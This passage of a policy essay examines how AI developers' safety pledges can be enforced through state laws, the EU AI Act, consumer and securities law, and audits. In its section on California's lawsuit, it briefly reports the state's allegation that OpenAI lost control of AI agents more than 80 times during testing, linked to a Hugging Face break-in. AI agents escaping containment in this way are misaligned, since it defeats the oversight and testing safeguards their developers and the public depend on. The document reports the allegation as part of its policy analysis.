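The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. X might therefore escape part of its own framework by signing a defence contract with incompatible terms.

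Outsiders can complain about a breach but can't make the attorney general act. The Midas Project had already complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. In September 2026 it complained again, claiming that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

New York's RAISE Act was originally much tougher. The version that the legislature passed in 2025, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

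As amended, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state attorney general will enforce the act from 1 January 2027, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee developers. The framework must be in writing, but it doesn't have to be signed for the act to apply.

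### Commitments that the EU can make binding

The EU's AI Act contains a procedure for making a voluntary promise binding. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Before the European Commission asks a developer to reduce such a risk, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the developer offers commitments during the dialogue, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

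X could offer its compute cap this way. The Commission's decision would be the written record, so X would not need to sign a contract or receive payment, although it would benefit from the end of the inquiry. X could no longer change the cap by editing its website. But the Commission can't use Article 93(3) to adopt a pledge that X published earlier and doesn't want to repeat. X has to offer the pledge in the dialogue, and it probably will only if it expects a worse outcome otherwise.

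European competition law has had a similar procedure since 2004. In 2009 Microsoft committed under it to offering Windows users a choice of web browsers until 2014. A software update in 2011 left out the choice screen, and about 15 million users never saw it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. However, the Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance, and the fault lasted 14 months. Anybody with a new computer could have noticed the missing screen, whereas an oversized training run would be far harder to see from outside.

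Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the act, withholding information or access, and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Unlike the competition rules, it doesn't list breaking a binding commitment as a separate ground. X might argue that the Commission must first request a measure and can fine X only for ignoring the request. A court would probably resist a reading that made the commitments so easy to break, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by adding that ground.

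The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that has just paid for a large training run, losing the European market could be worse than the fine.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has some legal effect. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, while other developers must show compliance another way. The chapter on safety and security requires signatories to write a framework with measurable risk tiers and give the European Commission an unredacted copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

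Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would still have to prove an infringement of the act. When setting a fine, it must take into account any commitments made under the code or Article 93(3). The act doesn't specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine, but a developer that had tried to keep them would expect a reduction.

### Deception law and unsigned promises

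Consumer law applies even to promises that nobody signed or wrote down. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Soon after the White House announced the tech companies' 2023 commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce them. The FTC can act on a promise made in a blog post or at a public event, and it considers the overall impression the promise gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer".

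Regulators have enforced voluntary pledges before. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The law firm Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so judges have had few chances to set limits on this kind of enforcement.

The FTC must show that X misled people, and a broken promise alone does not prove that. X misleads readers if it leaves the cap on its website while training a larger model, but the case is much weaker if X withdraws the cap first. The statement must also matter to consumers. Parents care whether a chatbot is safe for their children, but few subscribers choose one because of the compute used to train it.

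The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order, often by agreement, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. So even a case about an unsigned promise can end with a signed one that is much easier to enforce. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports at the end of September 2026 that the FTC was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

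Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under state consumer law on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, including suicides, but it also covers OpenAI's 20% compute pledge. Florida uses the pledge as evidence of how Altman runs the company and doesn't list it among the statements it alleges were deceptive. The closest statement on that list is that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing".

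That was probably a sensible choice, because Florida has to show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. It would struggle to prove that anybody subscribed to ChatGPT because of the number of chips OpenAI had promised its researchers. Each wilful violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, deals more directly with safety frameworks. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure conditions with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The case centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according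 to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

OpenAI rejects California's framing of the case. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the incident and the safeguards it had strengthened.

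The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws suit the facts better in some ways. SB 53's duty to report a "critical safety incident" mostly applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause damage on a catastrophic scale, and the Hugging Face break-in apparently did neither. The older laws also let Bonta ask for court orders and OpenAI's profits, whereas SB 53 allows only penalties.

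Bonta could also demand evidence before he sued, whereas an investor or charity would normally have to sue first. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But a subpoena doesn't guarantee cooperation, and California complains that OpenAI supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages.

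The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts. If it treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI companies would owe at most

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If a court instead counted each Californian who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation, each company could owe $2.5 billion for one million readers. Courts have some freedom to choose how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a very large number of separate communications.

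The appeals court also removed about $42 million for sales conversations, because the state had not proved what the sales staff said. Deception law doesn't require a writing, but the lack of one still helped the company.

### Promises to people who buy shares

Securities law covers spoken statements too, but signing a document can expose a person to liability. Before an American company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors must sign the registration statement. If it contains a materially false statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue everyone who signed, although individuals have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care.

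A developer that describes its compute cap in a prospectus therefore has a strong reason to describe it accurately. It also has a reason to call the cap voluntary and warn that it may change. The warning would not excuse X if X was already breaking the cap when it sold the shares, but it would help if X changed its mind a year later.

In its November share-offering filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold. That statement was partly an opinion, because it depended on what the company expected from future models. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, investors can challenge an opinion in a registration statement if the company didn't believe it, included a false fact in it, or misled readers by leaving something out. They can't win merely because the forecast was wrong.

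The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also sue over safety claims. In 2023 the mining company Vale paid $55.9 million to settle allegations that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, one of which collapsed in Brazil in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC doesn't have to prove that investors lost money. Private investors who sue normally do, and that would be difficult if breaking the cap raised X's share price.

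### OpenAI's agreement with California

Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. Either could have sued to try to block the company's restructuring in 2025, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose it. That September, they wrote to the board that safe deployment of AI would be "required and enforced by our respective offices" (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025)).

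California put the resulting terms in a contract-like document, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. It has most of what the sample pledge lacks:

- **A promisee.** Bonta entered into it on behalf of the people of California.
- **An exchange.** He agreed not to object to the restructuring.
- **Signatures.** A lawyer signed for each side, and the document confirms that both had authority to bind their parties.
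- **A court.** The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes.
- **A limit on withdrawal.** The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Delaware Attorney General Jennings instead issued a Statement of No Objection after securing similar commitments as a condition, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Most claims on a public pledge fail because members of the public usually have no right to sue, a problem an attorney general can solve by representing them.

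The terms are mostly about who makes safety decisions. When directors of OpenAI's for-profit company decide a safety or security question, they must consider only its mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair can't sit on the for-profit board. The committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

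The agreement sets no compute cap and specifies no capability that obliges OpenAI to stop. The committee can halt a release but has no duty to do so. However, Not For Private Gain quotes trial testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it twice "formally requested a delay of models."

Several details make the agreement weaker than it first appears. It calls OpenAI's commitments "Representations", a word lawyers often use for statements of fact, though it introduces them with "It is therefore agreed". A court would probably treat the statements about what OpenAI "will" do as promises. The agreement sets no penalty, so the usual remedy would be an order to comply. It provides that the safety committee will keep its authority, but also requires OpenAI to notify Bonta before materially changing that authority, which suggests that OpenAI may do so. The only OpenAI party is the nonprofit,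 not the for-profit company that it controls and that runs the business.

The most precise terms have been the easiest to check. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit board. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, accepts that OpenAI met this term about six weeks early, when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. But Not For Private Gain could call OpenAI only "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider nothing but the mission on safety questions, because outsiders can't see why the directors decided as they did.

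Bonta's bargaining position was strongest before he signed. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. He might have grounds, since he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him all the material facts. But a judge would find it much harder to unwind a completed restructuring than to block a proposed one.

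His November lawsuit shows how much it matters what a commitment covers. He already had a signed agreement with OpenAI, but he could have sued under the laws cited at the head of his complaint without it. The agreement has no clause on how to isolate dangerous models during tests or how closely to monitor them. If it had, he could have asked the court to enforce that clause without first proving deception or a nuisance.

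A settlement of the suit could add such terms. If a judge approved them as a court order, OpenAI would risk contempt of court by breaking them. A state could also ask for a signed commitment from a developer that wants a government contract or public money for a data centre. The compute cap from the investor's contract would need little change beyond naming the attorney general in place of Y.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

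The table compares the main routes.

| Route | What triggers liability | Who may act | Main sanction | Does a writing or signature matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a framework, missing a required report, or misleading people about risk or compliance | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Writing required, signature irrelevant |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar failures | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Writing required, signature irrelevant |
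| EU AI Act | Infringing the act or ignoring a requested measure | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on sales | A formal decision makes a commitment binding; signing the code helps to prove compliance |
| FTC Act | Misleading consumers | FTC | An order, then penalties for breaking it | Neither required |
| State consumer law | Misleading or unfair conduct | State attorneys general and some consumers | Up to $2,500 per violation in California, or $10,000 in Florida if wilful, and court orders | Neither required, but a writing helps with proof |
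| Securities law | Materially misleading investors | SEC and investors | Damages, penalties and repayment of profits | People who sign a registration statement can be personally liable |
| OpenAI's agreement | Breaking its terms | California's attorney general | Probably an order to comply | Signed document |

Whether these sanctions would deter X depends partly on what a large training run costs. In a 2024 paper, "The rising costs of training frontier AI models", Ben Cottier and five co-authors estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the most expensive would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. X's illustrative 58-day run would cost a similar amount, about $830 million for 278 million chip-hours at an assumed $3 each.

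Suppose a run that breaks the cap costs X $1 billion and brings in $1.3 billion. The gain is $300 million, as in the investor's contract, so if X has a 50% chance of having to pay, the penalty must again be at least $600 million to offset the gain.

| Rule | Largest penalty for one violation | Expected cost to X |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| SB 53 before the cut | $10 million | $5 million |
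| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | $50 million |
| SB 1047, repeat violation | $300 million | $150 million |
| EU AI Act, if X's turnover is $20 billion | $600 million | $300 million |

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The maximum would have risen with the size of the run, whereas SB 53's maximum stays at $1 million however much X spends.

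The SB 53 penalty for a single violation is one three-hundredth of X's gain, so X would still profit even if it were certain to pay. It would also have profited under the original $10 million penalty. To reach $600 million, California would need to prove 600 separate violations, and the act doesn't explain how to count them. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it would need to prove 240,000 violations by a single defendant, which is plausible only if the court counts violations by person or by message.

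Of the fines in the table, only the EU's is large enough, and only for a developer with at least $20 billion in turnover. The Commission must also consider proportionality, so X would not expect to pay the maximum.

A court order can deter much more than a fine. If an authority stops X from using or selling the model at all, X loses the $1 billion it spent on training. Where *p* is the probability of that happening, X breaks even when

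(1 − *p*) × $300 million = *p* × $1 billion

which gives *p* ≈ 0.23. X would lose money on average if it had even a one-in-four chance of losing the model. The calculation assumes that the order covers every market and comes before X has earned anything. An order that applied only in Europe, or arrived a year after release, would cost X much less.

Small penalties may still influence a developer. A lawsuit can reveal embarrassing documents, frighten business customers and lower the share price. The developer's managers might also want to obey the law whatever the fine. But a legislature that wanted the penalty itself to deter a billion-dollar breach would have to link it to the cost of the training run or the company's turnover.

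Public enforcement could also make breaches easier to discover. SB 53 protects employees who manage serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections may do more to deter X than the $1 million penalty, because an insider could give Attorney General Bonta the evidence for a larger claim under another law. Lawmakers removed the same protection for contractors, some of whom might see the records of a training run.

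Congress is considering other approaches. "The strongest AI bills yet," a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three main proposals, all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. None had become law at the time. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.

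Prior approval would change X's calculation, because X would have to satisfy the regulator before earning anything from the model. Under the other laws, X can release the model first, and an official has to find out about the breach afterwards. Even with prior approval, the regulator might not learn that X had broken a compute cap in training unless it asked for the training records.

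## Check whether written pledges are kept

Investor Y's contract gives an auditor access to Developer X's training records. Most people checking whether a developer has kept its word lack that access and must rely on what the company publishes. Researchers have used such published information to audit the main AI pledges since 2024. They have learned a good deal about what companies disclose, but much less about what companies do, or whether a signature or formal wording makes a company more likely to keep its promise.

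### How to audit a pledge

An auditor can work in four steps:

1. List the promises, copying each from a dated original and separating any that share a sentence.
2. Decide what evidence would show that the company has kept each one.
3. Score the company, preferably with two people working separately.
4. Send the company the draft and publish its reply.

The second step should come before anyone looks at the evidence, because a scorer who likes a company may otherwise accept weaker proof from it. It also shows which promises outsiders can check. The Seoul companies promised to publish a safety framework, which anyone can check on their websites. They also promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. To check that, an outsider would need test results the companies may never publish, including results for models they never release.

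### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues applied their 30 yes-or-no indicators to all 16 companies that had joined the 2023 White House commitments, a total of 480 judgments. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest, many of which were difficult because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". The researchers decided that a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed.

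The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%), although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
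| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The text gives the company zero for protecting model weights, which makes the average 17%, while the detailed scores give it full marks, which makes the average 23%. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers published every individual score, so readers can find the source of the discrepancy and see that it hardly affects the overall average.

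The 92% overstates how well companies did, because those that made no audio or image models received full credit for marking such content. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

### Disclosure and conduct

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. X would score zero for protecting its model weights if it had excellent security but never mentioned it, while a rival would score 100% if it published a detailed security policy and ignored it.

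Disclosure is an especially poor measure of security, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Anthropic lost a point because its policy described access controls without specifically stating that they restricted access to model weights. The low average is therefore good evidence that the public couldn't tell how well companies protected their weights, but only weak evidence that the protection was bad. Of the eight commitments, only public reporting required companies to publish evidence of what they had done.

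The scoring could also be generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also cannot show that the pledge changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. To measure the effect of signing, a researcher would need to know what the same companies would have done without the pledge.

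Giving companies a chance to reply can correct some errors. Wang and colleagues don't describe doing this in their study, but they discuss an earlier MIT Technology Review article for which Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories how they had carried out the commitments, and six answered.

A reply isn't always useful to an auditor. In an emailed statement published by the Brennan Center (2025), Amazon wrote that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments" and gave general examples such as red-teaming. An auditor would learn more by asking Amazon about one commitment at a time and requesting a dated document for each.

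### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 12 of the 20 companies had done so. Six had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but neither document covered severe risks as the commitments required. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counts eight companies as having broken the promise.

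Publishing a document was only part of the commitment. When the deadline arrived in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully met it.

The frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. But a company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, which shows that much better documents were already possible. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, had a possible conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42,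 which came third.

This audit also covers documents rather than conduct. Stelling and colleagues mention one case in which a company's conduct didn't match its document. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, despite committing in its framework to share test results. xAI's draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds.

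An auditor needs to know which version of a pledge applied on a given day. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Of the changes that mattered, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of cases, the company did not disclose both the specific change and its direction in its own account of the revision. The figure was 30% when companies got credit for mentioning the general subject of the change. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

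These figures need some caution because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked about a third of the results individually, but no second person coded them independently. This probably doesn't affect the broad pattern, since many unannounced changes remain even under the lenient test. Since version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each revision showing every change to the text.

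Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a file with different text under the same version label or web address. Two people could download what seemed to be the same framework and get different promises. A signed and dated copy would show which text the company had committed to.

The most recent broad audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was published in July and covers nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies after considering 37 indicators, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Mistral, which had promised at Seoul to publish a framework, received an F. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause.

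The index is broader than an audit of the Seoul commitments, since two of the nine companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never joined them. It also relies more on judgment, because each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence. The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risks, but the index did include a survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine completed it. Mistral did not, but told Axios that the index penalised companies that release their model weights. That objection may be fair for some indicators, but releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework.

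None of these audits can establish whether a developer followed its framework inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. One remedy would be to let an independent reviewer see internal test results and interview staff. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

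### Experiments on promises

If outsiders can't see whether a developer keeps its promise, it matters whether the form of the promise affects the developer's behaviour. No experiment has tested this on AI companies, but economists have studied promises between strangers who can't see what the other person does.

In "Promises and Partnership" (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg paired people in a game for real money. Player A could stay out or trust player B. If A trusted B, B chose whether to roll a die.

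| Choices | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | $5 | $5 |
| A trusts B, and B doesn't roll | $0 | $14 |
| A trusts B, and B rolls | $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case $0 | $10 |

Rolling the die costs B $4 but gives A an expected payment of 5/6 × $12 = $10. If A receives nothing, she can't tell whether B cheated or the die showed a one. An outsider often has similar trouble judging an AI developer, because neither an accident nor a year without one proves how careful the developer was.

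When the players could not communicate, 20 of 45 Bs (44%) chose to roll. When B could first send A a message in his own words, 28 of 42 (67%) chose to roll. Many of the messages contained unenforceable promises.

In "Bare promises" (2010), Charness and Dufwenberg limited B to sending either a ready-made promise to roll or a blank message. The ready-made promise had little or no effect compared with having no messages. People may feel less committed to words they didn't write, or a promise that takes no effort may give the other player very little information.

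The contrast complicates the case for a writing rule. Standard wording such as "intending to be legally bound" helps a court, but an executive may feel less committed to it than to a promise in her own words. All 20 Seoul companies accepted the same text. The experiment can't show how a company would treat standard wording that a court might enforce, because the players risked only a few dollars and faced no penalty for lying.

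People might keep promises because they care about their own word, or because they don't want to disappoint someone relying on them. Christoph Vanberg separated these motives in "Why do people keep their promises?" (2008). Pairs of players exchanged messages before they knew which of them would make the decision. Vanberg then gave half of the decision-makers a new partner. The new partner didn't know about the switch, so they might expect the decision-maker to keep a promise someone else had made.

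Almost three-quarters of decision-makers who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner acted generously. Just over half did so when they had a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. The new partners had much the same expectations as the original ones, so the difference suggests that people care about keeping their own word in particular.

That is a reason to worry about promises that outlast the people who made them. If X's chief executive publishes a compute cap and then resigns, her successor may feel less bound by it, though a contract with the company would still bind X. The experiment can't show how strong this effect is in a company, where several people share the decision and shareholders may lose money if the promise is kept.

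In Zev Eigen's "When and Why Individuals Obey Contracts" (2012), people online accepted a standard-form contract that committed them to a long and tedious task. Eigen varied how they consented and how the website responded when they tried to stop. Reminding people that they had promised was more effective than threatening legal consequences. People were also more likely to keep to the contract if they had some say in its terms.

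Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a signed commitment, and it suggests that legal language doesn't automatically make people more likely to keep their word. But someone who abandons an online survey knows that nobody will sue her, while a developer's lawyers will warn it that a state attorney general could.

A well-known finding that people are more honest when they sign a form before filling it in is unreliable. It comes from a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four co-authors, which compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom. Part of the evidence came from a car insurance company, whose customers supposedly admitted to driving about 10% more miles when they signed first. In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The following year, outside researchers showed that the insurance data contained fabricated figures,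 and the journal retracted the paper. A legislature should not expect AI developers to be more honest because they sign at the top of a form.

### Personal signatures

A signature may have more effect if the person who signs can be punished for lying. The California Senate's *SB 1047* (2024), in its 16 April version, would have required many developers of very large models to certify each year that they were complying with it. According to the bill's official summary, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign "under penalty of perjury". An officer who knowingly signed a false certificate could therefore have committed a crime, even though the penalties for breaking the safety rules were civil.

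The April version was also meant to make the promises easier to certify. It required each developer to have a written safety protocol detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The protocol had to identify the tests and results that would reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. An officer certifying compliance with such a protocol would have known fairly well what she was swearing to. If X had promised only "adequate safeguards", she could have signed with little risk, because a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that she knew the certificate was false.

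Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, a month before the veto, so nobody has seen how AI executives would respond to such a rule.

Financial regulation provides some evidence. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of about 950 large American companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts, most of them by 14 August 2002. "Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?" (2007), by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, examined the results using an event study, which compares a company's share price around a particular date with what movements in the wider market would predict.

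They found no significant reaction when executives certified the accounts or failed to. Investors may already have worked out which companies had reliable accounts. But Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that, among the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order, the shares of those that certified early rose by 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected. Banks are difficult for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned something new from a sworn statement. AI developers are at least as difficult to assess, which makes the result for banks a little more relevant to them.

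Neither study shows whether executives became more careful. A share price can stay flat because the signature changed nothing, or because investors expected honest accounts anyway. X's share price would be even harder to interpret, since investors might welcome a broken compute cap.

Research on auditors comes closer to measuring conduct. Since 2009, the partner in charge of a British company's audit has had to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that several measures of audit quality improved after the change, and that audits became more expensive. But when American audit firms later had to name the partner publicly, without a personal signature on the report, Lauren Cunningham and three co-authors (2019) found no clear improvement. The signature might explain the difference, but the two countries differ in many other ways. If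 the British result applies to AI companies, X's chief technology officer might check the compute records more thoroughly before signing a certificate in her own name, provided that what she certifies is as definite as a set of accounts.

AI executives personally signed the September White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk among the signatories.

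It will be hard to learn from this whether personal signatures work. All six companies signed on the same day, so none can serve as a comparison for the others. Several also faced new legal duties in 2026 that could produce the same improvements. The promised external auditor may be more useful than the signatures, especially if the companies publish the auditor's findings.

### Pledges on chemicals and climate

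Other industries have longer records with written pledges. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed member companies to safety and environmental principles. Members had to join the programme from 1989, but the association didn't use outside auditors in the early years and had no effective way to punish companies that ignored the principles.

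Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), using government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 factories between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had probably used membership to improve their reputation without changing much.

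Heavier polluters were more likely to be members, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and still found that members' factories produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar factories owned by non-members. This is fairly strong evidence that a formal public commitment can fail when nobody checks or punishes its members. It doesn't show that a commitment with outside audits would also fail. The chemical association later required its members to obtain independent certification.

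The researchers could do this work only because American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government from 1987, whether or not they belonged to the programme. No equivalent public record exists for training runs or internal safety tests. If every large developer had to report its training compute in the same way, researchers could compare companies that had promised to limit it with those that had not.

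Climate targets are more like a compute cap, because a company typically promises to reach a stated number by a stated year. "Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes" (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
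| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

Almost four times as many companies stopped reporting on their targets as admitted missing them. Only three of the 88 admitted failures received any media coverage, and the researchers found no significant effect on share prices or environmental ratings. Companies had received better press and better ratings when they announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and lose little if it missed it.

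The 61% doesn't prove that most of the targets worked, because some companies probably chose targets they expected to meet anyway, and the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020. Emissions targets also differ from AI safety commitments, since a missed emissions target rarely creates an immediate danger that would attract reporters. But the study shows that a precise number and a deadline are not enough if nobody checks the result. Anyone who cares about OpenAI's 20% compute pledge should ask for the final figures when it ends in July 2027.

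X's contract could deal with this by requiring a final report by 1 March 2029, whether or not X kept to the cap. The chief technology officer would sign the report, the auditor would check it, and X would have to publish it. Failing to publish it would itself be a breach, so X could not avoid the consequences by silently dropping the promise.

None of this research isolates the effect of a legal writing requirement. The laboratory promises had no legal force, the executives who certified accounts were swearing to facts under a new legal duty, and the chemical and climate pledges were already in writing. A direct test would compare similar developers making the same promise, with only some of them subject to a rule requiring a signed document. Researchers may never be able to run such a test, because there are only about a dozen large developers and they differ in many other ways.
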